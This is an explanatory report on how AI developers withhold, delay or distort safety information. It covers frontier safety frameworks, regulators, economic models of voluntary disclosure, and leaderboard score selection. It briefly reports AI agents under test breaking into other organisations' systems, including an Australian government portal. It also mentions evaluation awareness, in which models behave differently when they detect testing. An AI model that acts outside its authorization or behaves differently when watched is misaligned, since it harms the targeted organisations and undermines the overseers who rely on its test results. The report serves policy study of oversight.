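# How safety information is withheld, delayed and distorted between AI developers, regulators and the public

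## What AI developers know and who depends on them to tell it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do most of the work of testing them for dangers. They see how a model behaves in training, what it can do before they add safeguards, and what goes wrong when their own staff use it. Governments deciding whether to restrict a model, and the people it could harm, depend mostly on what the developer tells them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side has facts relevant to a decision that the other cannot easily get.

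Developers publish safety information mainly in two kinds of document. A system card (some companies call it a model card or model report) is the report a developer releases with a model, covering its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A frontier safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated danger level.

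### What developers know and outsiders lack

AI developers often do not disclose which data they used for training, which safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report also says that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor for emerging risks, and about how well safeguards work.

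Outsiders cannot learn what developers know by building a comparable model, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Studying public products is not enough either, because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Developers can use a model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, long before they release it or without ever releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report the capabilities of such models, how staff use them, the safety measures around them and who governs them.

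Bengio and colleagues distinguish this problem from gaps in scientific understanding. Developers themselves cannot always predict what a model will do or explain why it did it. Even a regulator with access to all of a developer's files would not learn what the developer had been unable to measure.

Their account synthesises other people's work and gives no estimate of how much companies hold back. It also dates from February 2026, before the European Union (EU) could enforce its rules on the largest models and before the summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test got into other organisations' systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which officials cannot see into development and a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any of them knew that it existed. This scenario shows what a lack of reporting would permit, but is not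 evidence that it has happened.

### The path of a finding

Suppose a new model does far better than expected in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether it could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Several people have to act before anyone outside the company hears of the result. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), describes one version of this process. The steps may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

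OpenAI first decides whether to test a model at all. It commits to testing every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents it uses only internally if they mark a substantial advance. When it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides. The first tests are automated. Their results go into a Capabilities Report for the panel, along with any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how the panel interprets them, so whoever compiles the report helps decide what counts as noteworthy.

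The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research. Test scores alone do not determine the conclusion, which OpenAI describes as a holistic judgement of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The panel may have good or bad reasons for concluding that a model with a worrying score has not crossed the threshold, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which.

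The panel only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and may decide without the panel. The same leadership appoints the panel's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but directors have to know there is something to ask about before they can use these powers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. However, it states that the determinations "may be reviewed" with the panel and overseen by the committee, and does not commit to bringing every one to them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the panel's recommendation, within limits for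 highly sensitive material.

What a regulator hears next depends on whether the company treats the matter as a test result or as an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorization, including during training or testing. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, test results go into a formal model report, while incidents go to a response team. The company then decides whether any law requires it to report the incident, or whether telling outsiders is advisable anyway. The developer is therefore the first to apply the legal definition to its own case. US state laws use a narrow definition, the "critical safety incident", and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judge that none of the agent breakouts up to November 2026 had clearly met it. An alarming test result that caused no harm may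 fall outside the reporting duties altogether, and according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a US company may have no clear obligation to make it public.

The public gets a system card, which the company itself writes. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category of danger it tracks and its reasons for deploying, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise covers major deployments, so a model that the company never releases may never get a card. Even so, most developers offer less. Of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), three commit to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments.

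On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary. OpenAI was still testing, had paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that further evidence now put the model at Critical.

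The public therefore learned of an uncertain result 25 days before it learned of the firm one. OpenAI points to a similar announcement in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level for biology. This is evidence that developers are not uniformly secretive, although OpenAI also wrote the scale, ran the tests and worded the announcement. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

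### Who receives it

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the providers of general-purpose AI models. It gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and publishes some of its findings. In the summer of 2026 it reported publicly on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Mythos, according to a news story on US congressman Ted Lieu's official website.

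In the US, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates models in cooperation with their developers. In August 2026 the administration was still designing a process for evaluating models before release. Companies did not yet know how to engage the government, how long a review would take or what officials hoped to learn from it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services will do the same under a law that takes effect in January 2027.

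Regulators can learn of safety incidents before the public does. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the news became public. Regulators can also hear from people outside management. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox that the AI Office runs for engineers, contractors and compliance staff. Their reports reach the office without going through the panel, the chief executive or the board.

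### Four ways the information can go wrong

A developer may never measure a danger, or may measure it badly. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that its approach to assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. They also describe evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. In one experiment they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Developers can also miss incidents when they happen. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic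 identified three intrusions by its models only when it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs.

A developer withholds information when it has a result that a particular outsider never receives. One form of this is selective reporting, in which a company publishes some results and holds back others because of what they show. A result can also go unreported because a lawyer found no duty to report it, or because two teams each assumed the other had reported it.

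The disclosure lag is the time between an event, or the developer's discovery of it, and the day a given outsider learns of it. The same incident can therefore have a short lag for the AI Office and a long one for the public. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal, the company apologised for waiting to complete its internal investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Careful investigators wait for the full facts, but the wait left the Australian government uninformed for a month.

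Finally, a developer can mislead readers even when every sentence it writes is true. For example, a system card might give only post-mitigation results, from tests run after the developer added its safeguards. Readers would learn how the model behaves with safeguards, but not what it could do for someone who bypassed them, which pre-mitigation results would show. The statement "Our testers found no serious risk" can also mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, especially when the testers had little access or time.

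Safety information can be withheld, delayed or distorted without anyone intending to deceive. Competition may be enough to cause this. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and a team short of time will run fewer tests even if nobody has decided to hide anything. That outsiders were misinformed is therefore not by itself evidence that someone meant to mislead them. These failures are also hard to tell apart from outside. If a test result is missing, the company may not have run the test, may be withholding the result, or may be about to publish it.

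### Reasons for secrecy that deserve respect

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Bengio and colleagues accept three reasons for disclosing little about training data: protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and making models more secure. A company that published its training methods in full would give rivals work it had paid for. Publishing the details of a dangerous-capability evaluation is a more serious problem, because the prompts that drew out help with a pathogen, or the software flaw that a model found, would help an attacker as well as a regulator. For this reason, Microsoft promises to publish evaluation results "with care taken to minimize information hazards". Privacy is another reason, since logs of misuse contain users' conversations, and an incident report may expose a victim's weaknesses before the victim has fixed them. *What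 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that openness about AI-driven research could also speed up the race between companies, though it considers this risk minimal.

These grounds for withholding information justify less secrecy than companies may be tempted to claim. Most of them apply to details, so a developer can still disclose that a model crossed a threshold, how many tests the developer ran and what it decided, without publishing dangerous prompts. They are also much stronger reasons against publication than against a confidential report to a government body, although every additional copy of a secret increases the risk of theft. Withholding information about training data can protect a trade secret, but Bengio and colleagues note that it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. An outsider who sees only the redaction cannot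 tell why the information was removed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The people who know most about a hidden finding are the ones who may be hiding it, so researchers study withholding indirectly. They use economic models to identify when a firm gains by staying silent and to predict which results companies will tend to withhold, given assumptions about what buyers and regulators understand. These models cannot show that any company actually withheld a result. Controlled experiments can establish cause, such as whether seeing only some test results leads people to form a false belief, but the setting is artificial and the participants may be nothing like a safety team or a regulator.

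Audits of system cards and frameworks count what companies publish and what they leave out. They cover many companies on the same terms, but auditors can see only that a result is missing, not why. Chronologies of incidents measure the lag between discovery and disclosure, but only for incidents that came to light, and often using a discovery date that the developer itself supplied. Records that the company does not control, such as the logs of an organisation that an AI agent broke into, allow a direct check of the company's account when they exist.

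Only testimony and internal documents can show a developer's motives. The few people who speak out are self-selected, and some have grievances or lawsuits, so a document written at the time is better evidence than a recollection. Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, but the developer limits their access and time and sometimes sets terms for publication. Disclosure laws make it possible to compare what companies reported before and after they had a duty to report. For AI, that comparison has barely started. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect companies' practices, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

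## What economic models predict about voluntary disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who knows more about a product than its buyers will, under certain conditions, tell them everything, including the bad news. If those conditions held for AI developers, a law against lying would be enough to get them to publish their test results, without a law requiring it. But the conditions are strict, and later economists worked out what a company will hide when one of them isn't met.

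### Unraveling

Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows its safety score, which ranges from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), with all scores equally likely. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot publish a false one. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect.

If all developers stayed silent, customers would expect the average score, 0.5. A developer with a score of 0.8 would be underrated, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 0.5. The developers still silent score between 0 and 0.5, so customers expect 0.25 from them. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by publishing, which lowers the expectation to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling.

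Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose what they know. A buyer who hears "There are at least six apples in the box" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". In this model, even a monopolist discloses everything, because buyers assume the worst consistent with what it tells them.

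Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and suggests that the same analysis could cover a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. A rational buyer's opinions are correct on average, so the salesman could do better than full disclosure in some cases only by doing worse in others. Since he never does worse, he gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom acknowledges that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know" as well as each piece of data.

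### When disclosure is costly

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a fixed cost, and a company publishes only results good enough to justify it. The higher the cost, the better the results must be before the company publishes them (summarised in Richardson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

If developers with safety scores below a threshold t stay silent, customers expect a silent developer to have a score of t/2. A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between staying silent, which earns it t/2, and publishing, which earns it t minus the cost k, so t = 2k. At a cost of 0.1, developers withhold every score below 0.2, and at a cost of 0.5 nobody publishes. Customers are not deceived on average, because they know that silent developers score below the threshold, but they cannot tell a developer at 0.19 from one at 0.01.

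An AI developer's cost of publishing might come from revealing a trade secret to rivals or a weakness to attackers. This cost may fall over time, for instance once engineers have fixed the weakness. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Christina Zhu notes that falling costs could explain why companies report some figures late. If the cost k falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and a developer with a score of 0.3 publishes once the cost has fallen. A developer with a score of 0.8 would have published at once, so the model predicts that the public will wait longer for bad results than for good ones.

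*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that unraveling can still lead to full disclosure when disclosure has a fixed cost, provided extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Outsiders then take silence as such a bad sign that even companies with poor results disclose, to distinguish themselves from the worst. The paper also lets the cost vary between companies in ways outsiders cannot see. When the researchers fitted this version of the model to managers' voluntary earnings forecasts, they found a substantial number of negative surprises, which the classic models with a single known cost would rule out. It is unclear whether AI developers would behave like these managers.

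### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Managers also withhold information that no rival could exploit. Dye (1985) proposed an explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, outsiders don't know whether a manager has anything to report, so one with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, and the threshold below follows from their equation.

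Suppose a developer has a safety score with probability p, and otherwise never ran the test. It cannot prove that it has no score. If developers with scores below t stay silent, a silent developer is one of two kinds. With probability 1 − p it has no score, and customers expect 0.5 from it. With probability pt it is hiding a score between 0 and t, which averages t/2. The expected score of a silent developer is therefore

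[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer at the threshold is indifferent between publishing t and receiving this value. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0,

which has the solution t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a developer has a score (p) | Scores it withholds | Share of all developers hiding a score | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
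|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | below 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | none | 0% | n/a |

Hiding is most common when three-quarters of developers have a score. If testing is rare, there is little to hide, and if it is nearly universal, customers take silence as a sign of a bad score. As testing spreads through an industry, the number of withheld results can therefore rise before it falls. The model also implies that requiring developers to state only which tests they ran would lead many of them to publish the results too. Once customers know that a developer has a score, p is 1 for that developer and unraveling starts again.

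Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two obstacles in one equation. At p = 0.9, adding a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.24 to about 0.35. According to Jung and Kwon, the threshold can fall when investors learn of bad news independently. Managers may then disclose information they had withheld, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. A developer that publishes a mediocre result just after outsiders have found a problem may therefore have had that result for some time.

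### Hidden testing

A developer also decides how many tests to run, and can keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Suppose the scores were random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer that ran nine tests and published only the best score would report 0.9 on average. A reader who knew about all nine tests would discount that score, but anyone who thought there had been only one would be badly misled.

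Milgrom analyses a version in which the buyer knows how many results exist but can absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. A system card cannot include every test run either, so some selection is unavoidable. Selection becomes a problem when readers do not know how many results the developer had to choose from.

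*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) gives an example in which a professor asks a dean for a raise. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She will give a small raise if her estimate rises to about 40%, and a large one if it rises to 80%. The professor picks a lenient test that all good research passes, along with three-eighths of bad research. A pass raises the dean's estimate to 40%. But the professor can then secretly run a second, conclusive test. If the research passes, he shows both results and gets the large raise. If it fails, he shows only the first result and keeps the small raise.

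A dean who understands this will not accept the first result on its own, since a professor with good research would have shown her the second. The professor's best response is to start with a stricter test that only a sixteenth of bad research passes. A pass then raises the dean's estimate to 80% and earns him the large raise, so he gains nothing from further secret testing. Sceptical readers can thus push a developer towards harder tests, but only if they suspect that it is also running hidden ones. Lou's professor can hide only his later tests, whereas a developer can leave out an unwelcome result from anywhere in the sequence.

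*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models an experimenter who commits publicly to one experiment and can then run more in private. If outsiders know that the experimenter could have run at most ten more, the experimenter can prove that nothing is missing by publishing ten further results, even uninformative ones. Without a known maximum, the experimenter cannot prove this and may be worse off, because outsiders discount favourable evidence that would have persuaded them if they had known it was complete. An AI developer can rerun an automated test many times at little cost, so outsiders have no obvious maximum to assume. A developer with nothing to hide would therefore gain from registering its tests in advance or letting an auditor inspect its logs.

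Dai and colleagues have in mind drug companies, which register some trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. Even a legal duty to report has worked poorly. A study they cite found that only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials required to report results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

### Whether to look for problems at all

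A developer can also avoid learning about a problem. Let q be the chance that a model has some problem, and c the cost of searching for it. Fixing the problem is worth b to the developer. Reporting it costs F, which covers lost sales, delays and legal trouble. If the developer does not report the problem, outsiders discover it with probability d, in which case the developer pays a penalty P. For simplicity, a search always finds the problem if there is one, and a developer that reports it does not also pay P.

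A developer that stays ignorant expects to lose qdP. One that searches and reports expects to gain q(b − F) − c. Searching and reporting is better than ignorance if

q(b − F + dP) > c.

Once the developer has found a problem, it has already paid for the search, so it only has to choose between fixing the problem quietly, at the risk of a penalty, and fixing and reporting it. It reports if the cost of reporting is less than the expected penalty for hiding the problem (F < dP). If F is larger than dP, it hides whatever it finds, and it searches only if the expected benefit of the repairs alone exceeds the cost of searching (qb > c).

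In a hypothetical example, a developer faces a 20% chance of a problem. Searching for it costs $1.5 million, fixing it is worth $10 million, and reporting it costs $8 million. The penalty is $40 million if outsiders find a problem the developer hasn't reported. If they have a 25% chance of finding it, the expected penalty is $10 million, which is more than the cost of reporting. The expected benefit of searching is 0.2 × ($10 million − $8 million + $10 million) = $2.4 million, which is more than the cost of searching, so the developer searches and reports any problem it finds. If the chance of discovery falls to 10%, the expected penalty is only $4 million. The developer still searches, because the expected value of fixing the problem is 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, but it doesn't report what it finds.

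Now suppose a government responds by raising the penalty to 100, but only for developers that knew about the problem. The expected penalty for hiding it is 10, so the developer would report anything it found. But ignorance still costs it only 4 if a problem exists, so the expected gain from searching, 0.2 × (10 − 8 + 4) = 1.2, is less than the cost. The developer stops looking, and nobody fixes the problem. Heavy punishment for concealment can therefore backfire unless there is also a duty to test, or a penalty for failing to find what a reasonable search would have found.

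The terms in this calculation reflect ordinary commercial and legal pressures. A reputation for safety and the prospect of avoiding an expensive failure later both raise b. F is high if a written finding can serve as evidence in a lawsuit, or if investors and customers react badly to it. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that staying silent can also lead to litigation, which would raise P in this model. The value of d depends on outsiders' access and is clearly above zero, since outsiders have sometimes found problems before the company disclosed them. The calculation leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor able to sue. A developer that ignores this harm will search less than the public would want.

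Publication can also help attackers, which adds to F. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that this reason for secrecy weakens as AI makes software flaws easier to find, because attackers will find them with or without disclosure. The defender then has a head start only while it has the newest model and its attackers are a generation behind. This argument supports a short delay to fix a flaw, but offers little reason to keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

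### How competition changes the payoffs

In the example, the developer with a 25% risk of discovery reported its problem because reporting cost 8 and the expected penalty was 10. Suppose it is also racing a rival for a prize worth 200, and pausing after a report would cut its chance of winning by five percentage points. That adds 10 to the cost of reporting, bringing it to 18, so the developer now stays silent.

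Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race between two developers for a large prize. A careful developer works at speed 1, while a careless one skips safety steps and works at speed s, but with probability r has a setback that loses it everything. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has been earning more.

If both developers are careful, each expects half the prize. If both are careless, they finish s times as fast, so they earn s times as much per round of work, but only with probability 1 − r, where r is the risk of a setback. Both do better by being careful if s(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/s. If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, for example, both do better by being careful when the risk of a setback is above 33%.

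But a careless developer takes the whole prize when it races a careful one. Over two races, one against a careful opponent and one against a careless one, a careless developer wins one and a half prizes, three times the half prize that a careful developer wins. Carelessness therefore spreads unless r > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in the same example. When r is between 33% and 78%, the race leads both developers to be careless, even though both would be better off if both were careful.

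Han and colleagues include a chance that a careless developer is caught and loses that round's earnings. In a short race this makes almost no difference, because a round earns far less than the final prize. The simulation that illustrates the two boundaries sets these at 4 and 10,000, with a 50% chance of detection, and neither boundary depends on that chance. In a race of a million rounds, careless development becomes rare once detection is likely enough. Applied to disclosure, this implies that P has to grow with the prize. A fine that deters a company selling an ordinary product may not deter one that expects to win a far more valuable market. This is an inference from the model, which covers safety precautions rather than reporting.

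Racing also affects how much developers know. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a developer that tests successive AI systems for dangers. Under market pressure, spending on new tests falls quickly, and the systems eventually become too advanced for the existing tests. Developers then increasingly underestimate the danger and take longer to notice that a system has crossed a threshold, which they cannot disclose until they know about it.

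Secrecy can in turn make the race harder to slow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a level of capability that could cause a disaster for both. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this secrecy in its own race model, where a company's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. A company that can see its rival holding back has less reason to rush, so disclosure to rivals has a benefit that the search-and-report calculation omits, although the first company to disclose bears the disadvantages alone.

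### Where AI developers depart from the models

Grossman's argument covers statements that a third party can check at negligible cost, such as a count of apples. It excludes claims such as a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Much of what developers publish about safety is closer to the doctor's claim. A benchmark score may be checkable, but "the remaining risk is acceptable" is a judgement that readers cannot verify. The models also assume that sellers know the quality of what they sell, while developers often have no reliable measure of the danger they are supposed to report.

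Grossman proposes a full warranty as a substitute for disclosure when nobody can check a product's quality in advance but everybody can see it break down. Buyers will assume that a seller who offers less is hiding something. This might work for ordinary failures of an AI product, but it would not work for a catastrophe whose cost exceeded the developer's assets, or for harm that nobody could trace to a particular model.

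The models also have a single audience that wants one thing. AI developers face customers, investors, regulators, rivals, courts and attackers, and the same result can be good news to one and bad news to another. A high score on a test of hacking ability suggests a powerful product to an investor and a dangerous one to a regulator. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability, the announcement both warned of a danger and advertised the model. An investor who assumes the worst about a silent developer assumes that its model is weak, while a regulator who does so assumes that it is dangerous, so the response to silence does not push the developer in one direction as it does in Grossman's market.

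A developer may also gain nothing by being open, because of how the regulator acts on what it learns. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) give the example of a buyer who tells a monopolist the most she would pay and is then charged exactly that. They show that when the informed side gains nothing by revealing everything, unraveling can fail, and many outcomes between silence and full disclosure can be stable. A developer would have the same reason to stay vague if it expected the regulator to use every admission to impose the strictest conditions the developer could bear.

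Unraveling also requires people to be suspicious of silence and able to act on that suspicion. Some may not infer bad news from silence, which laboratory experiments can test. Others may be suspicious but unable to act. Grossman's buyers can refuse to pay, but a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company that built the model.

Some departures from the model's assumptions favour disclosure. Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again, in order to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. AI developers deal with the same regulators and large customers year after year, so a developer caught hiding a result can expect less trust the next time it reports a good one.

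## Experiments on selective reporting and misleading test results

A laboratory experiment suggests that many people are not suspicious enough of silence for unraveling to occur. Other studies examine how a developer can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish or how to score a test.

### Whether people read silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or silence. The researchers also asked players what they believed about the other side.

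Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not fully unravel into complete disclosure. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers, however, were not sceptical enough and judged senders who disclosed nothing too favourably. Their actions fitted their stated beliefs, so they weren't just playing carelessly.

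A hypothetical game shows why withholding is profitable when receivers overestimate what is hidden. Suppose the sender has a whole number from 1 to 5 and earns more when the receiver guesses high, while the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. If senders hide only 1 and 2, the best guess after silence is 1.5, so a sender with a 2 gains by disclosing it. But if receivers guess 2.5 after silence, a sender with a 2 can raise the guess by half a point by hiding it. Senders who understand their audience will keep hiding such numbers as long as receivers guess too high.

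Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting in this way when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of system cards are in a similar position because they rarely learn what a developer left out, and when they do, it may be months later. A regulator, however, can ask questions and might be more suspicious than a participant in a laboratory experiment.

### Publishing the best of many scores

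Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Developers can also enter unreleased models on leaderboards under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many variants this way, and that the public saw a score only for the variant the developer released. To count the unreleased variants, the researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, compared with ten for Google and seven for Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard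 for image tasks.

These attributions are approximate because a model can be wrong about who trained it. The three months also happened to cover Meta's launch. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta. The researchers never saw the 27 scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Singh and several of her co-authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

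A model's score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. A model entered once is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but a developer that enters several models and keeps the highest score will tend to keep a lucky one. Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is about 6.3 points for a model with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents.

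If the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected excess of the highest score over the true one depends only on the standard error and the number of variants:

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
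| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

The top scorer among ten equally good models will on average score about 1.5 standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues approximate this error as √(2 ln N) standard errors for N variants, which overstates it as 2.1 for ten.

The paper's simulation produces much larger gains because its variants differ in true ability. The paper is inconsistent about the size of these gains, giving about 100 points from testing ten variants in a summary of the findings but about 50 from testing 20 in the main text. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

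### The leaderboard operators' reply

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, focused on this point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that the 100-point gain came from that choice rather than from Chatbot Arena data. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted on the released model. It added that any gain beyond this must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

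This last argument is partly right. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, σ the standard error, and m the number of standard errors from the table. On average, the winner's measured score exceeds the average variant's true score by m√(τ² + σ²). A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. With ten variants, a τ of 20 points and a σ of 6.3, the gain is about 32 points, of which 29 are real and 3 are luck, so someone who wants to use the released model is barely misled.

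But someone who wants to know how good a developer is at building models can still be badly misled. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers, and the one whose models were weaker on average ranked higher because it could choose its best variant while its rival entered only one. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies did not address this kind of selection. He thought the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well the companies were doing.

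A higher score may also reflect little more than skill at pleasing Arena voters. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different proportions of Arena data. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a separate test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a poor guide to how people would have voted, because it has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

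Singh and colleagues also tried multiple submissions on the real leaderboard. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between those.

LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance would often produce a gap as large as the observed 17 points. But a developer that kept only the higher score would have moved up four places by chance. The experiment confirms that selecting the higher score can improve a developer's ranking, but two pairs of models are too few to measure the average gain.

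LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes would remove most of the luck from the winning variant's score, but the other variants' scores would remain hidden. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants.

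### How many hidden variants a ranking can survive

On most leaderboards, outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many a developer could have tried before its published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that at least one of its variants was better than the rival.

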